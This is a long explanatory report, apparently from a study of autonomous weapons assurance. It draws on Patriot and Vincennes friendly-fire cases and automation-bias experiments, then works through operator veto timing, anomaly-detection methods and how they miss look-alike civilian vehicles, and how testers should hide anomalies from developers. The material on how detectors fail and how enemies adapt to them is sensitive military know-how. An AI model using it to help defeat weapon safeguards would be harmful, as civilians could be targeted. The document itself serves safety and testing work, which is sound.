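The Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado, descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was flying straight at them. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired.

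The missing reply seemed to confirm what the screen showed, but the crew were repeating one of the computer's own tests, because the Patriot's software already treated the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile. The Tornado's equipment had failed, most likely because of a power fault that gave no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot crew had not loaded a second set of codes that all coalition aircraft used. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry called the crew's battery "autonomous", meaning that it was isolated from other units, not that it lacked a crew.

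The crew probably had time to avoid the mistake, because the inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and given them little practice at recognising false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, reports that American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. Telling operators to follow the rules more carefully would therefore not have saved the Tornado.

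In April a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. In Scharre's account, interference created a false missile track, and the crew readied their launcher without realising that, in automatic mode, it would then fire. He suggests that the missile may simply have homed in on the nearby F/A-18. The accounts disagree about what the operators were looking at, but in both, people at several sites accepted the same error. Adding reviewers does little good if they all rely on the same data.

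The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even a tiny rate of misidentifying friendly aircraft could lead to deaths. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army study of how people and the system worked together, reports that two of the 11 American engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. That percentage is more relevant for judging an operator than the error rate across all sorties, because the operator reviews only the cases that software has already identified as threats.

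Hawley blames *automation bias*, an unwarranted reliance on a machine's recommendations. MIT Technology Review explains that Patriot operators saw the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the training courses, which consisted largely of routine drills, never covered this. According to Hawley, the Army's inquiry concluded that the Patriot was too deadly a weapon for crews trained to so low a standard.

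None of these investigators concluded that crews were useless. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing recommended operating the Patriot manually and keeping batteries in contact with other units. The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control, with better displays and training. Scharre argues that a fully automatic Patriot could have shot down many more friendly aircraft. This is plausible, because the conditions that led to the loss of the Tornado could easily have recurred, but nobody can test it against the historical record.

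### When the machine was right

In 1988, the crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct data and shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's statements with recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew had reported an F-14 fighter descending towards them.

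The captain had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, more than three times as long as the Patriot crew had. The ship's large displays did not show altitude, so operators had to read changing numbers on a small screen and work out whether the aircraft was climbing. One operator also probably picked up a military code from another aircraft at the airport. The investigators thought that stress and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part, because the crew expected an attack and interpreted what they saw accordingly.

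Teaching crews to distrust their computers might therefore have saved the Tornado, but it would not have saved the airliner. Crews need to know when a computer is likely to be wrong, and need displays that make contrary evidence hard to overlook. Such mistakes still happen. Janes reports that the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024; both aviators survived.

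*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a similar mistake on land. Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, recalls a 2009 battle in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to indicate the same enemy movement. He gave permission to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He still wants people to make lethal decisions in close ground combat, with AI combining sensor data and pointing out contradictions. He is more willing to accept autonomous weapons in the air, where he thinks targets are easier to tell apart. The Patriot and *Vincennes* cases cast doubt on that distinction, because targets can also be hard to identify in a sky full of friendly or civilian aircraft.

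### What experiments add

Inquiries examine disasters, so they miss cases where an operator prevented one. Experiments can measure both failures and successes. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice described as coming from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The researchers did not assign knowledge at random, so the results don't prove that a short course creates overconfidence. They are still a reason to test operators after training instead of assuming that any training helps.

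*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested how a robot's advice affects people's decisions to use lethal force. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to classify one of them from memory and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. In both a laboratory experiment with 135 participants and an online one with 423, participants reversed their decision in most cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent. They were not trained soldiers and had no second source to consult, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a military crew.

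The procedure should make disagreement between the operator and the software a reason to stop, without requiring the operator to prove the software wrong. Suppose an operator is right 70 per cent of the time, the software is right 95 per cent of the time, their errors are independent and half of the vehicles are valid targets. If the software identifies a target and the operator disagrees, the software is still right with a probability of 0.89. An operator who asks only which of them is more likely to be right would reasonably defer every time, and so would never use the veto. But 0.89 is below the illustrative threshold of 0.95 given earlier for attacking near empty ground, so the munition should abort.

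People do better as supervisors when they know something that the machine does not. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. Where people alone outperformed the AI, however, the combination tended to do better than either. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025) asked 2,784 participants to review AI suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably, and participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged. A weapon's operator should therefore be able to abort without first having to explain why.

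As software improves and its mistakes become rarer, its operator may also become worse at spotting those that remain. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in images resembling airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

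### Thirty seconds to stop an attack

An attentive operator still needs enough time. A munition that flies at 50 metres per second and begins its attack 1,500 metres from the target arrives in 30 seconds. This munition is faster than the invented one and starts from further away. All the figures are illustrative.

| Step | Seconds needed | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| Attack begins | – | 30 |
| Signals travel both ways | 1 | 29 |
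| Display processes the image | 2 | 27 |
| Operator decides | 15 | 12 |
| Munition turns away | 5 | 7 |

The 7 spare seconds have to cover every other delay, such as an operator looking at a different screen. The budget should also allow for a slow decision, not an average one. The operator has at most 22 seconds to decide, so if one decision in ten takes longer than that, the operator will be too late in a tenth of attacks even if they start deciding immediately.

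If four munitions attack at the same time and one operator judges them one after another, the decisions alone take 60 seconds. Only 22 seconds are available, so the operator can judge the first munition, but the other three will pass the last abort point before the operator has judged them. To review all four, the operator would need the attacks to start 3,400 metres away or about 13 seconds apart.

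Attacks can overlap even if nobody plans to launch them together. Suppose each munition attacks once, at a random moment during a 30-minute flight. If two attacks begin less than 8 seconds apart, the operator will be too late for the second. The chance of this is about 5 per cent with four munitions and about 33 per cent with ten. It will probably be higher in combat, because a column of vehicles may trigger several attacks at once.

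If the operator has only a veto, any attack they have no time to review goes ahead. A developer can avoid this by allowing only one munition per operator to attack at a time.

### The American dispute over speed

The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Senator Joni Ernst told a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026 that the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace Directive 3000.09 was not designed for. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the directive needed updating, citing new threats and lessons from Iran. One of his examples was a space-based interceptor that might have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of its launch.

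Critics of military AI testified on 16 September at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body in the House of Representatives. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and three research institutions. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports testimony that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, and doubts about whether one person can supervise several systems. A week later, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) described a letter in which Democratic lawmakers raised the possibility that weak governance had led to faulty AI-assisted operations. The letter does not establish that AI caused an error in any particular strike.

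The two sides are partly talking about different weapons. An interceptor has to act within seconds or minutes, and few civilian objects other than space rockets look like a missile just after launch. Attacks on ground targets often allow more time, and their main difficulty is the number of targets. Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes for each target and software proposes 60 an hour. The army can employ ten reviewers, leave some targets waiting or cut each review to one minute. The last option is a decision about staffing and priorities, which the software does not force.

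### Making the veto real

In a passage that Hawley quotes, the Defense Science Board recommended that Patriot crews train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". For the invented munition, instructors could insert a frozen video image, a false position or a bus that the software labels as an armoured vehicle. Operators should meet these errors regularly during routine simulator shifts, because people look more carefully when they expect a test.

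Operators also need information that does not pass through the same software. A second drone could show the road from another angle, or a local unit could report refugees that the munition's camera missed. The display should at least show the original video, not only a label. The Patriot's missing reply shows why developers should trace each supposedly independent check back to its source.

Assigning fewer weapons to each operator shortens the queue of requests, and requesting help earlier gives the operator more time. If the faster munition alerted its operator 3,000 metres from the target, the spare time would rise from 7 seconds to 37. The image would show less detail at that distance, so the munition should send a clearer one as it approaches. Early requests work only if enough people are available to answer them. When the San Francisco blackout caused many Waymo cars to request confirmation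 at once, the replies came late.

An army can have a veto on paper that never stops anything. The absence of aborts in the records does not prove this. At the earlier illustrative rate of mistaken attacks on buses, there is about an 82 per cent chance that 200 flights will contain none to stop. Other signs are more revealing:

- operators accept attacks before the image has had time to load;
- they take no longer over unclear images than over clear ones;
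- their abort commands regularly arrive after the last abort point;
- in exercises, they let planted buses through about as often as real targets;
- commanders question every abort but never a wrong approval.

Exercises with planted errors also provide a catch rate for the safety case, which is the share of mistaken attacks that an operator stops. An operator who stops half of them reduces the chance of hitting a bus in 200 flights from about 18 per cent to about 10 per cent, and one who stops nine in ten reduces it to about 2 per cent. The developer should measure the catch rate with ordinary operators, at the end of a shift, supervising as many munitions as they would in combat. For flights where the link may fail, the rate has to include the attacks that nobody could watch.

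## Detecting that the weapon is outside its operating envelope

An operator can stop an attack only when somebody is watching it, and sometimes cannot stop it even then. When the operator cannot intervene, the fallback depends on the anomaly detector. For the hypothetical loitering munition, the detector must catch five kinds of anomaly.

| Anomaly | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from the permitted area or time | Wind carries the munition over the edge of its box | Compare position and clock with their limits |
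| Sensor fault | The camera keeps sending the same image | Compare each reading with the one before |
| Disagreement between sensors | Two position sources give different answers | Compare the sources with each other |
| Unfamiliar scene or object | Snow covers the fields, or refugees fill the road | Compare the image with the training data |
| Deliberate deception | A decoy imitates an armoured vehicle | Look for a mismatch between sensors, which a good decoy will not produce |

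The first three can mostly be detected by comparing a measurement with a limit. The fourth requires *out-of-distribution detection*, in which software that has learned what normal images look like flags those that differ. No method is specific to deception, since a deceiver tries to pass the other checks.

### Checks against fixed limits

A fixed check compares one measurement with one limit. Engineers can verify it completely, so it belongs in the simple monitor that runtime assurance relies on.

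Suppose the munition's two position estimates have independent errors, with standard deviations of 50 and 40 metres. Their difference then has a standard deviation of √(50² + 40²), or about 64 metres. The illustrative 200-metre limit on the difference is just over three times that, so ordinary error will rarely exceed it. But the check won't detect an error if a single cause shifts both estimates in the same way.

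Some departures from the operating envelope that seem to need machine learning to detect can be detected by checking one number, such as the difference between the current viewing angle and the nearest angle used in training. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks to recognise 40 types of civilian vehicle in images from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes. Networks trained on a single angle got 83 to 89 per cent of images right at that angle. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help.

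A munition can calculate its angle of view from its measured height and its estimated distance from the vehicle. It can then withhold classification when that angle is too far from those in its training data. This check takes a few lines of code and detects every such case, provided the height and distance are right.

Fixed checks cover only what engineers thought of and what a sensor can measure, which leaves out refugees on the road.

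### What counts as unfamiliar

A University of York survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), distinguishes three kinds of input that a recogniser may not handle reliably, using the example of a car that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign lies outside the operating envelope of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside the envelope, but the training data may contain too few pictures of it. A third sign may be common in the training data, but the network has failed to learn it. A detector that compares new images with the training data may catch the first two signs, but it is unlikely to flag the third because that sign resembles images in the training data.

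The survey also distinguishes *covariate shift*, where known things look different (as when a system trained on daytime camera images is used at night), from *semantic shift*, where new kinds of things appear or the labels change meaning. The munition can encounter both at once, for example when it sees a bus on a snowy road after training that included neither buses nor snow.

The appearance of objects in infrared images is especially prone to change. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) lists engine heat, thermal reflections, the heat that different materials retain and the effects of earlier weather as causes. A tank that has stood all night with its engine off may therefore look unlike the same tank after an hour's drive. A check on the current weather would not reveal the problem, because earlier weather is part of the cause. For ordinary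 aerial images, *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) provides simulated scenes under different weather conditions, so developers can vary the weather while keeping the type of scene the same.

### Confidence and energy

The cheapest learned method uses the recogniser's own confidence. For each class i, the network produces a raw score z_i. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

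p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j),

where the sum runs over all the classes. If the highest probability is low, the detector flags the image.

The weakness is that the probabilities must add up to 1 across the classes the network was trained to recognise. Suppose the only classes are "armoured vehicle" and "lorry", and their raw scores are 8 and 2. The probability of an armoured vehicle is then 0.998. If the scores are 2 and −4, the probability is again 0.998, although the evidence for each class is much weaker.

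The *energy score* keeps the information that softmax discards. It is

E = −log Σ e^(z_j),

and a higher value means a less familiar image. The two examples score about −8 and −2, so a suitable limit would flag the second and pass the first. Energy fails when an unfamiliar object strongly resembles a known class. A bus that produces raw scores of 8 and 2 gets the same energy as a real target.

In practice the improvement over plain confidence can be small. *TriScore* (2026) tested detectors on small photographs and handwritten digits from classes absent from the networks' training data. When one error rate was fixed at 5 per cent, the other averaged about 51 per cent across four test sets for both confidence and energy scores. Energy did better on digits and worse on one of the photograph sets. Hodge and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which no score was best in every case and plain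 confidence did best overall.

### Distance from the training data

Another approach measures how far an image lies from those in the training data. The network first reduces each image to a list of numbers, its features. The *Mahalanobis distance* then measures how far these features are from their average, allowing for how much each one normally varies. If the features are uncorrelated, the squared distance is

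d² = Σ ((x_i − μ_i) / σ_i)²,

where x_i is the value of a feature, μ_i its mean and σ_i its standard deviation. For correlated features, the full formula also uses their covariances.

A detector might use two uncorrelated features, a vehicle's length and its engine temperature, each measured in arbitrary units from the average training target. Their standard deviations are 1 and 2 respectively. A vehicle at (3, 2) has a squared distance of (3/1)² + (2/2)² = 9 + 1 = 10. If both features are normally distributed, 99 per cent of training targets score below 9.21, so a detector with that threshold flags this vehicle. A vehicle at (1, 4) scores 1 + 4 = 5 and passes. The second vehicle is further from the average in straight-line distance (4.1 units against 3.6), but it scores lower because most of its deviation is in temperature, which varies more.

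Suppose a bus has nearly the same length and engine temperature as a typical target, at (0.5, 1). It scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and passes easily. A stricter limit doesn't solve this, because about 78 per cent of the real targets score above 0.5. A limit low enough to reject the bus would also reject most of the armoured vehicles.

Real networks use many more features, and some of them, such as a row of windows, may separate buses from tanks. But a network learns whichever features helped it in training, so if it never had to tell tanks from buses, it may not have learned any that separate them. Two objects can differ greatly in meaning but share a texture or shape, which Hodge and colleagues call the feature gap.

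Results on photographs suggest that look-alikes remain hard to detect. Researchers call unfamiliar images "near" if they resemble the training classes in meaning and "far" if they do not. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) defines the usual measure, FPR@95, as the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the detector accepts 95 per cent of the familiar ones. On the difficult photographs in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a score from the Mahalanobis family was the best or close to it for every network, but no combination of network and detector had an FPR@95 below 64.4 per cent. One network averaged 21.2 per cent on other test sets but 65.0 per cent on this one, so a developer who reports only the first figure has given little evidence that the detector will catch look-alikes such as buses.

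The surest remedy is to train the recogniser to identify civilian vehicles as separate classes. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) merged cars, buses, tanks and military lorries into a single vehicle class to evaluate methods trained on civilian data. That suits a study of whether software can find vehicles, but a munition using the same class would treat every bus as a familiar object of its target class.

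Training data can include every class but lack images of some classes at certain angles. Shaya trained a network on images of most vehicle types at the test angle, but omitted that angle for a few types. When the omitted types' training images were 45 degrees from the test angle, the network recognised those types only 9.0 per cent of the time, compared with 22.4 per cent when no type had training images at the test angle. It mistook most of their images for types it had seen at that angle. Adding training data for some vehicles can therefore make a network more likely to misidentify others.

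An object may also never receive a score. Many systems first draw boxes around objects and then classify what is inside each box. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that the standard measures can't show when the first stage has missed an unfamiliar object. If the munition's software draws a box around a tank but not around the people beside it, a detector that scores only boxes will report that everything is normal. The munition therefore also needs a score for the whole scene.

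### Disagreement and reconstruction

A developer can also train several networks for the same task, each from a different random starting point, and flag images on which their answers differ. This *ensemble* works well on some sensor faults. *Von Mises Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (2026) simulated a car radar that progressively lost receiver channels and picked up noise. It measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal input. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Ensembles achieved 0.941 to 0.959, while networks that estimate their own uncertainty (evidential deep learning) achieved 0.974 to 0.991. Missing channels affect the whole signal, which probably makes them easier to detect than one odd vehicle in an otherwise normal image.

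Networks that learn from the same data can make the same mistake. Shaya blanked out the vehicle in images from MSTAR, a public set of radar pictures of ten military vehicles, and trained networks on what was left. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time, but using only the ground around the vehicle, a network first trained on photographs was right 73.3 per cent of the time and one first trained on radar images 79.2 per cent. Shaya did not test an ensemble, but two such networks could easily agree because both rely on the background. Hodge and colleagues consider ensembles and similar approximations inadequate for most safety-critical uses during operation.

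Another method measures *reconstruction error*. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. After training on normal images, the autoencoder should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the detector flags any image with a large average difference between the original and the copy. According to the survey, this method is less accurate for images close to the boundary of the training data, though combining it with the Mahalanobis distance helps.

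Averaging the autoencoder's error over a whole image also hides small objects. For example, a bus of 30 by 12 pixels fills about 0.1 per cent of a frame of 640 by 512 pixels. If the error is 1 on every normal pixel and 20 on every bus pixel, the average rises only from 1 to 1.02. The munition should therefore also calculate the error for each vehicle separately.

### Conformal prediction

All these methods produce a score, and somebody has to set the limit above which a score is too high. *Conformal prediction* sets that limit with a guarantee on the rate of false alarms. The developer collects scores from n normal images that were not used in training, sorts them from smallest to largest and picks the value in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable rate of false alarms. With 199 images and α = 0.05, the limit is the 190th smallest score. The probability that a new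 normal image exceeds it is then at most 5 per cent, whatever the distribution of the scores.

The guarantee covers false alarms but not misses, so a useless score can satisfy it. It holds only on average over many possible calibration sets. It also requires the new images to come from the same conditions as the 199 calibration images. After the first snowfall they no longer do, and the false alarm rate may rise far above 5 per cent.

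### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

A munition needs to detect when its recogniser will make a mistake. Every method so far measures something else, and the best evidence that the two differ comes from military radar. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues from the US Navy, the US Air Force and a contractor trained 50 networks to recognise ten military vehicles. They used simulated images with heavy noise added, and examined four of the networks closely. Their detector measured the distance from each new image to the nearest reference image of the same kind, and flagged images whose distance exceeded a limit set to flag about 1 per cent of normal ones.

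| Test images | Flagged | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without the added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, at angles like those in training | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a much steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of household objects, and random noise | 100% | No correct class exists |

The detector flagged every absurd input. It also flagged roughly half or more of the clean simulated images, although the networks classified almost all of those correctly. Among the real images at ordinary angles that the detector passed, 8 to 24 per cent were misclassified, depending on which of the four networks was used. The study's counts imply that, across the four networks, the detector caught between about a quarter and just over half of the mistakes on real images at ordinary angles. At the steeper angle, the network with the most flags was also the most accurate,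 although that set had only 114 images.

The score was of some use on the real images at ordinary angles, where each network had a higher error rate on flagged images than on the rest. But a safety argument that assumes the recogniser is correct whenever an image isn't flagged would fail on this evidence. The developer has to measure the recogniser's error rate on familiar scenes separately.

Shaya's results help explain how a familiar scene can mislead a network. A network that identifies vehicles partly by their background will do well as long as each vehicle appears against the same background as in training. Networks tested on new scenes fell from 96.8 per cent accuracy to 22.8 per cent. Hiding the background raised that to 30.8 per cent, so the background had been misleading them. For the munition, the dangerous case is a bus parked in the kind of field where the training images always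 showed tanks. The detector raises no alarm because the field looks normal, and the network treats the field as evidence of a tank.

### What the York survey concludes

Hodge and colleagues also criticise some researchers in their own field for treating "unfamiliar" as if it meant "unsafe" and then reporting a detector's accuracy as though it were a safety level. A system can handle many unfamiliar situations safely, and one that is right 99 per cent of the time can still cause serious harm in the remaining 1 per cent.

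The survey covers civilian machines, but most of its conclusions apply to weapons. It recommends that developers set a measurable requirement for the detector at the start of a project, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". It favours several kinds of monitor over one. It also argues that an ideal detector would ignore changes that don't matter to the task. Its example is a robot trained under white ceilings, which should still work under black ones. Similarly, a munition's detector should not trigger an abort just because a field has been freshly ploughed.

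Two gaps matter particularly for assurance. First, detecting near anomalies remains an open problem, and engineers respond to weak coverage by narrowing the operating envelope. Second, few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer report the worst case. For a munition with 11 seconds between the start of its dive and its last abort point, the worst-case run time is the most important figure.

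### Foundation models that choose the fallback

Foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad data, might detect dangers that no engineer listed. The York survey describes two systems, AESOP and FORTRESS, that use these models to help robots respond to danger. Researchers at Stanford University and the chip maker NVIDIA developed both systems.

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, present AESOP, which works in two stages. The first turns what a drone observes into a list of numbers called an embedding, and compares it with stored embeddings from normal flights. The anomaly score is

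s = −max (e_i · e_t) / (‖e_i‖ ‖e_t‖),

where e_t is the current embedding and e_i runs over the stored ones. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two, so the score is low when at least one earlier experience closely resembles the present one. This stage runs 20 times a second on a small onboard computer. If it raises an alarm, a large language model decides whether the drone should carry on or use one of several fallbacks. Meanwhile the drone follows a path that keeps those fallbacks within reach.

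In 500 simulated scenarios, AESOP always reached the fallback that the language model selected. A planner that did not allow for the model's response time succeeded in 23 per cent, and one that started planning only after the alarm succeeded in 15 per cent. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, but in the hardware tests GPT-4 took about 19 seconds on average with step-by-step reasoning, which is longer than the munition's entire 15-second dive.

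Even if the aircraft reaches the chosen fallback, that fallback may be the wrong choice. In a separate test on text descriptions, GPT-4 with reasoning called for a fallback in 89 per cent of dangerous cases and would have let the aircraft continue in the rest. It also called for a fallback in 10 per cent of harmless cases. Newer models may be faster and more accurate, but a developer would have to show that on the munition's own hardware and in the scenes it would encounter.

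FORTRESS, described in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), avoids the delay by doing the slow work in advance. During normal flight, a model that handles both images and text marks possible landing places, such as empty flat roofs. A language model lists general dangers, such as "near human", and conformal prediction sets the limit at which a description counts as too close to one of them. When an alarm comes, a conventional planner finds a path around the dangers to a landing place. FORTRESS doesn't raise the alarm itself, so the robot must already have a monitor that does.

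Its accuracy depended heavily on the embedding model. On data from a real walking robot, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe descriptions was 0.90 with one model and 0.66 with another. The model that scored highest on the boat data, at 0.97, scored 0.73 on the robot data. The image model also sometimes proposed landing places near people or cars, so it cannot be allowed to choose where the munition brings down a live warhead. It could suggest sites before launch for a person to check, and the munition would then fly only to approved sites.

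Hodge and colleagues call the safety assurance of foundation models a nascent field. They warn that these models are trained on so much data that it may already include the "unfamiliar" examples used to test a detector, which would make the detector look better than it is.

### An opponent who adapts

Unlike snow, an enemy can adapt to the detector. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists electronic jamming and deliberately misleading inputs among the things a radar recogniser must withstand, along with ordinary noise and changes in a vehicle's pose. Conformal prediction doesn't protect against such attacks, because its guarantee covers only images drawn from the same conditions as the calibration set, and an opponent chooses images for their effect on the system.

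The enemy can also change what its targets normally look like without touching the weapon. Suppose crews begin to cover their tanks with netting. At first the detector flags nearly every real target as unfamiliar, and the munitions return or land unused. Commanders will then want a looser limit, which also lets through more civilian vehicles that look slightly odd. If the developer instead retrains the detector on netted tanks, it may stop flagging a lorry under a tarpaulin.

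If the detector updates its definition of "normal" during flight, a gradual change could move the limit without anyone deciding to move it. The developer should update the detector only on the ground, retest it after each update, and give every approval an expiry date. Limits on area and time are more reliable because they don't depend on what the enemy's vehicles look like.

### Graded responses

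A graded scheme makes the munition's response stronger as evidence mounts that it is outside its operating envelope. With a single limit and a single response, the munition would either abandon flights over minor deviations or continue despite real warnings. The four basic responses are to gather more data, ask the operator, withhold fire and abandon the mission. The munition has to withhold fire during the other three, because attacking while it waits for a second image would defeat the purpose of the image.

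The scheme below uses the two-feature distance score from earlier. About 5 per cent of normal targets score above 5.99, and 1 per cent above 9.21. All the limits are illustrative.

| Finding | While searching | During a dive, before the last abort point |
|---|---|---|
| Score up to 5.99 | Continue | Continue |
| Score from 5.99 to 9.21 | Withhold fire and look again from another angle | Pull out, then look again |
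| Score above 9.21 | Withhold fire, send the images to the operator and try one other part of the area | Pull out and do not attack that vehicle again |
| A second high score elsewhere, or a failed check of area, time or navigation | Abandon the mission and fly to empty ground | Pull out, then do the same |

A second look is useful only if it brings new information. Ten frames from the same position will probably repeat the same mistake. A munition circling a vehicle at 100 km/h, at a radius of 100 metres, takes about 6 seconds to fly a quarter of the circle, and may then have a view of the vehicle's side instead of its front. The new angle should be close to those in the munition's training data.

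A set of images can be abnormal even if each image passes on its own. Ten images that each score 5 all pass, but their total is 50, and 99 per cent of sets of ten independent normal images total less than 37.6. A slowly fogging lens might cause this. Consecutive images of the same field are not independent, so the developer has to set the limit for the total using data from real flights.

When the munition refers a decision to the operator, it should report which check failed, because "vehicle unlike training data" and "camera image frozen" call for different decisions. If the operator doesn't answer or the link is down, the munition continues to withhold fire.

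A low anomaly score must never count as evidence in favour of an attack. The illustrative rule for attacking near empty ground requires a probability of at least 0.95 that the target is valid. That probability comes from the recogniser, and the detector only indicates whether the recogniser is working in conditions like those of its tests. The bus at (0.5, 1) has a very low anomaly score and passes the detector, so only the recogniser, the operator or the commander's choice of area can still prevent an attack on it.

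## Testing the anomaly detector before deployment

Before the loitering munition enters service, testers have to establish how often its anomaly detector misses an anomaly and how often it flags a normal scene. The work has seven steps:

1. Write down the operating envelope in terms that a tester can measure.
2. Build a catalogue of anomalies, some close to the envelope and some far from it.
3. Hide some kinds of anomaly from the developers.
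4. Choose the limit above which an anomaly score triggers a response.
5. Test the detector, the fallback and the operator together.
6. Repeat the tests in simulation, on a range and against a team that plays the enemy.
7. Test again after every change to the software or the data.

### The envelope and the anomaly catalogue

The munition's envelope, which so far reads "armoured vehicles on open farmland, by day, in clear air", is too vague to test. Testers need limits such as visibility above 5 km, the sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon and no snow on the ground (all illustrative). The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists requirements that are too broad, too narrow, subjective or untestable among the main difficulties in testing autonomous systems.

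Once the limits are on paper, testers can list the ways in which a flight might leave them.

| Source of trouble | Near the envelope | Far from it |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Thin haze, frost on the fields | Heavy snow |
| Vehicles | A bus, a tractor with a trailer | A fairground ride on a lorry |
| People | Two people walking beside a tank | A road full of refugees |
| Camera | A slightly fogged lens | A frozen or black image |
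| Navigation | A position error that grows slowly | Two positions 5 km apart |
| Deception | A decoy that only one sensor can expose | A crude painted shape |

Most of the trials should go to the near column, because a detector that catches every black image may still accept the bus as normal. The near column is also harder to fill. Hodge and colleagues point out that some data are too expensive or too dangerous to collect. They also give an example of a fault that is easy to forget, in which one software module works in Celsius while the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit.

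Anomalies can also occur together, and ten conditions with three settings each give 59,049 combinations, too many to test in flight. A well-chosen set of 15 cases can still include every possible pair of settings, so testers can at least find the failures that require only two conditions. The catalogue also needs plenty of normal scenes, including harmless oddities such as a freshly ploughed field, because testers can measure false alarms only on scenes that the detector should accept as normal.

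### Hiding some kinds from the developers

A developer who knows the test can train the detector to pass it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, therefore distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the software on the first, tune it on the second, and share the third with the testers. The testers withhold the fourth from the developers, and it must include new, out-of-distribution examples as well as familiar ones.

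The manual forbids any "common instance" between the hidden set and the others. A new photograph of a bus that already appears in another set would satisfy that rule, but it would reveal little about how the detector handles an unfamiliar kind of vehicle. Testers should therefore reserve whole kinds of anomaly for the hidden set.

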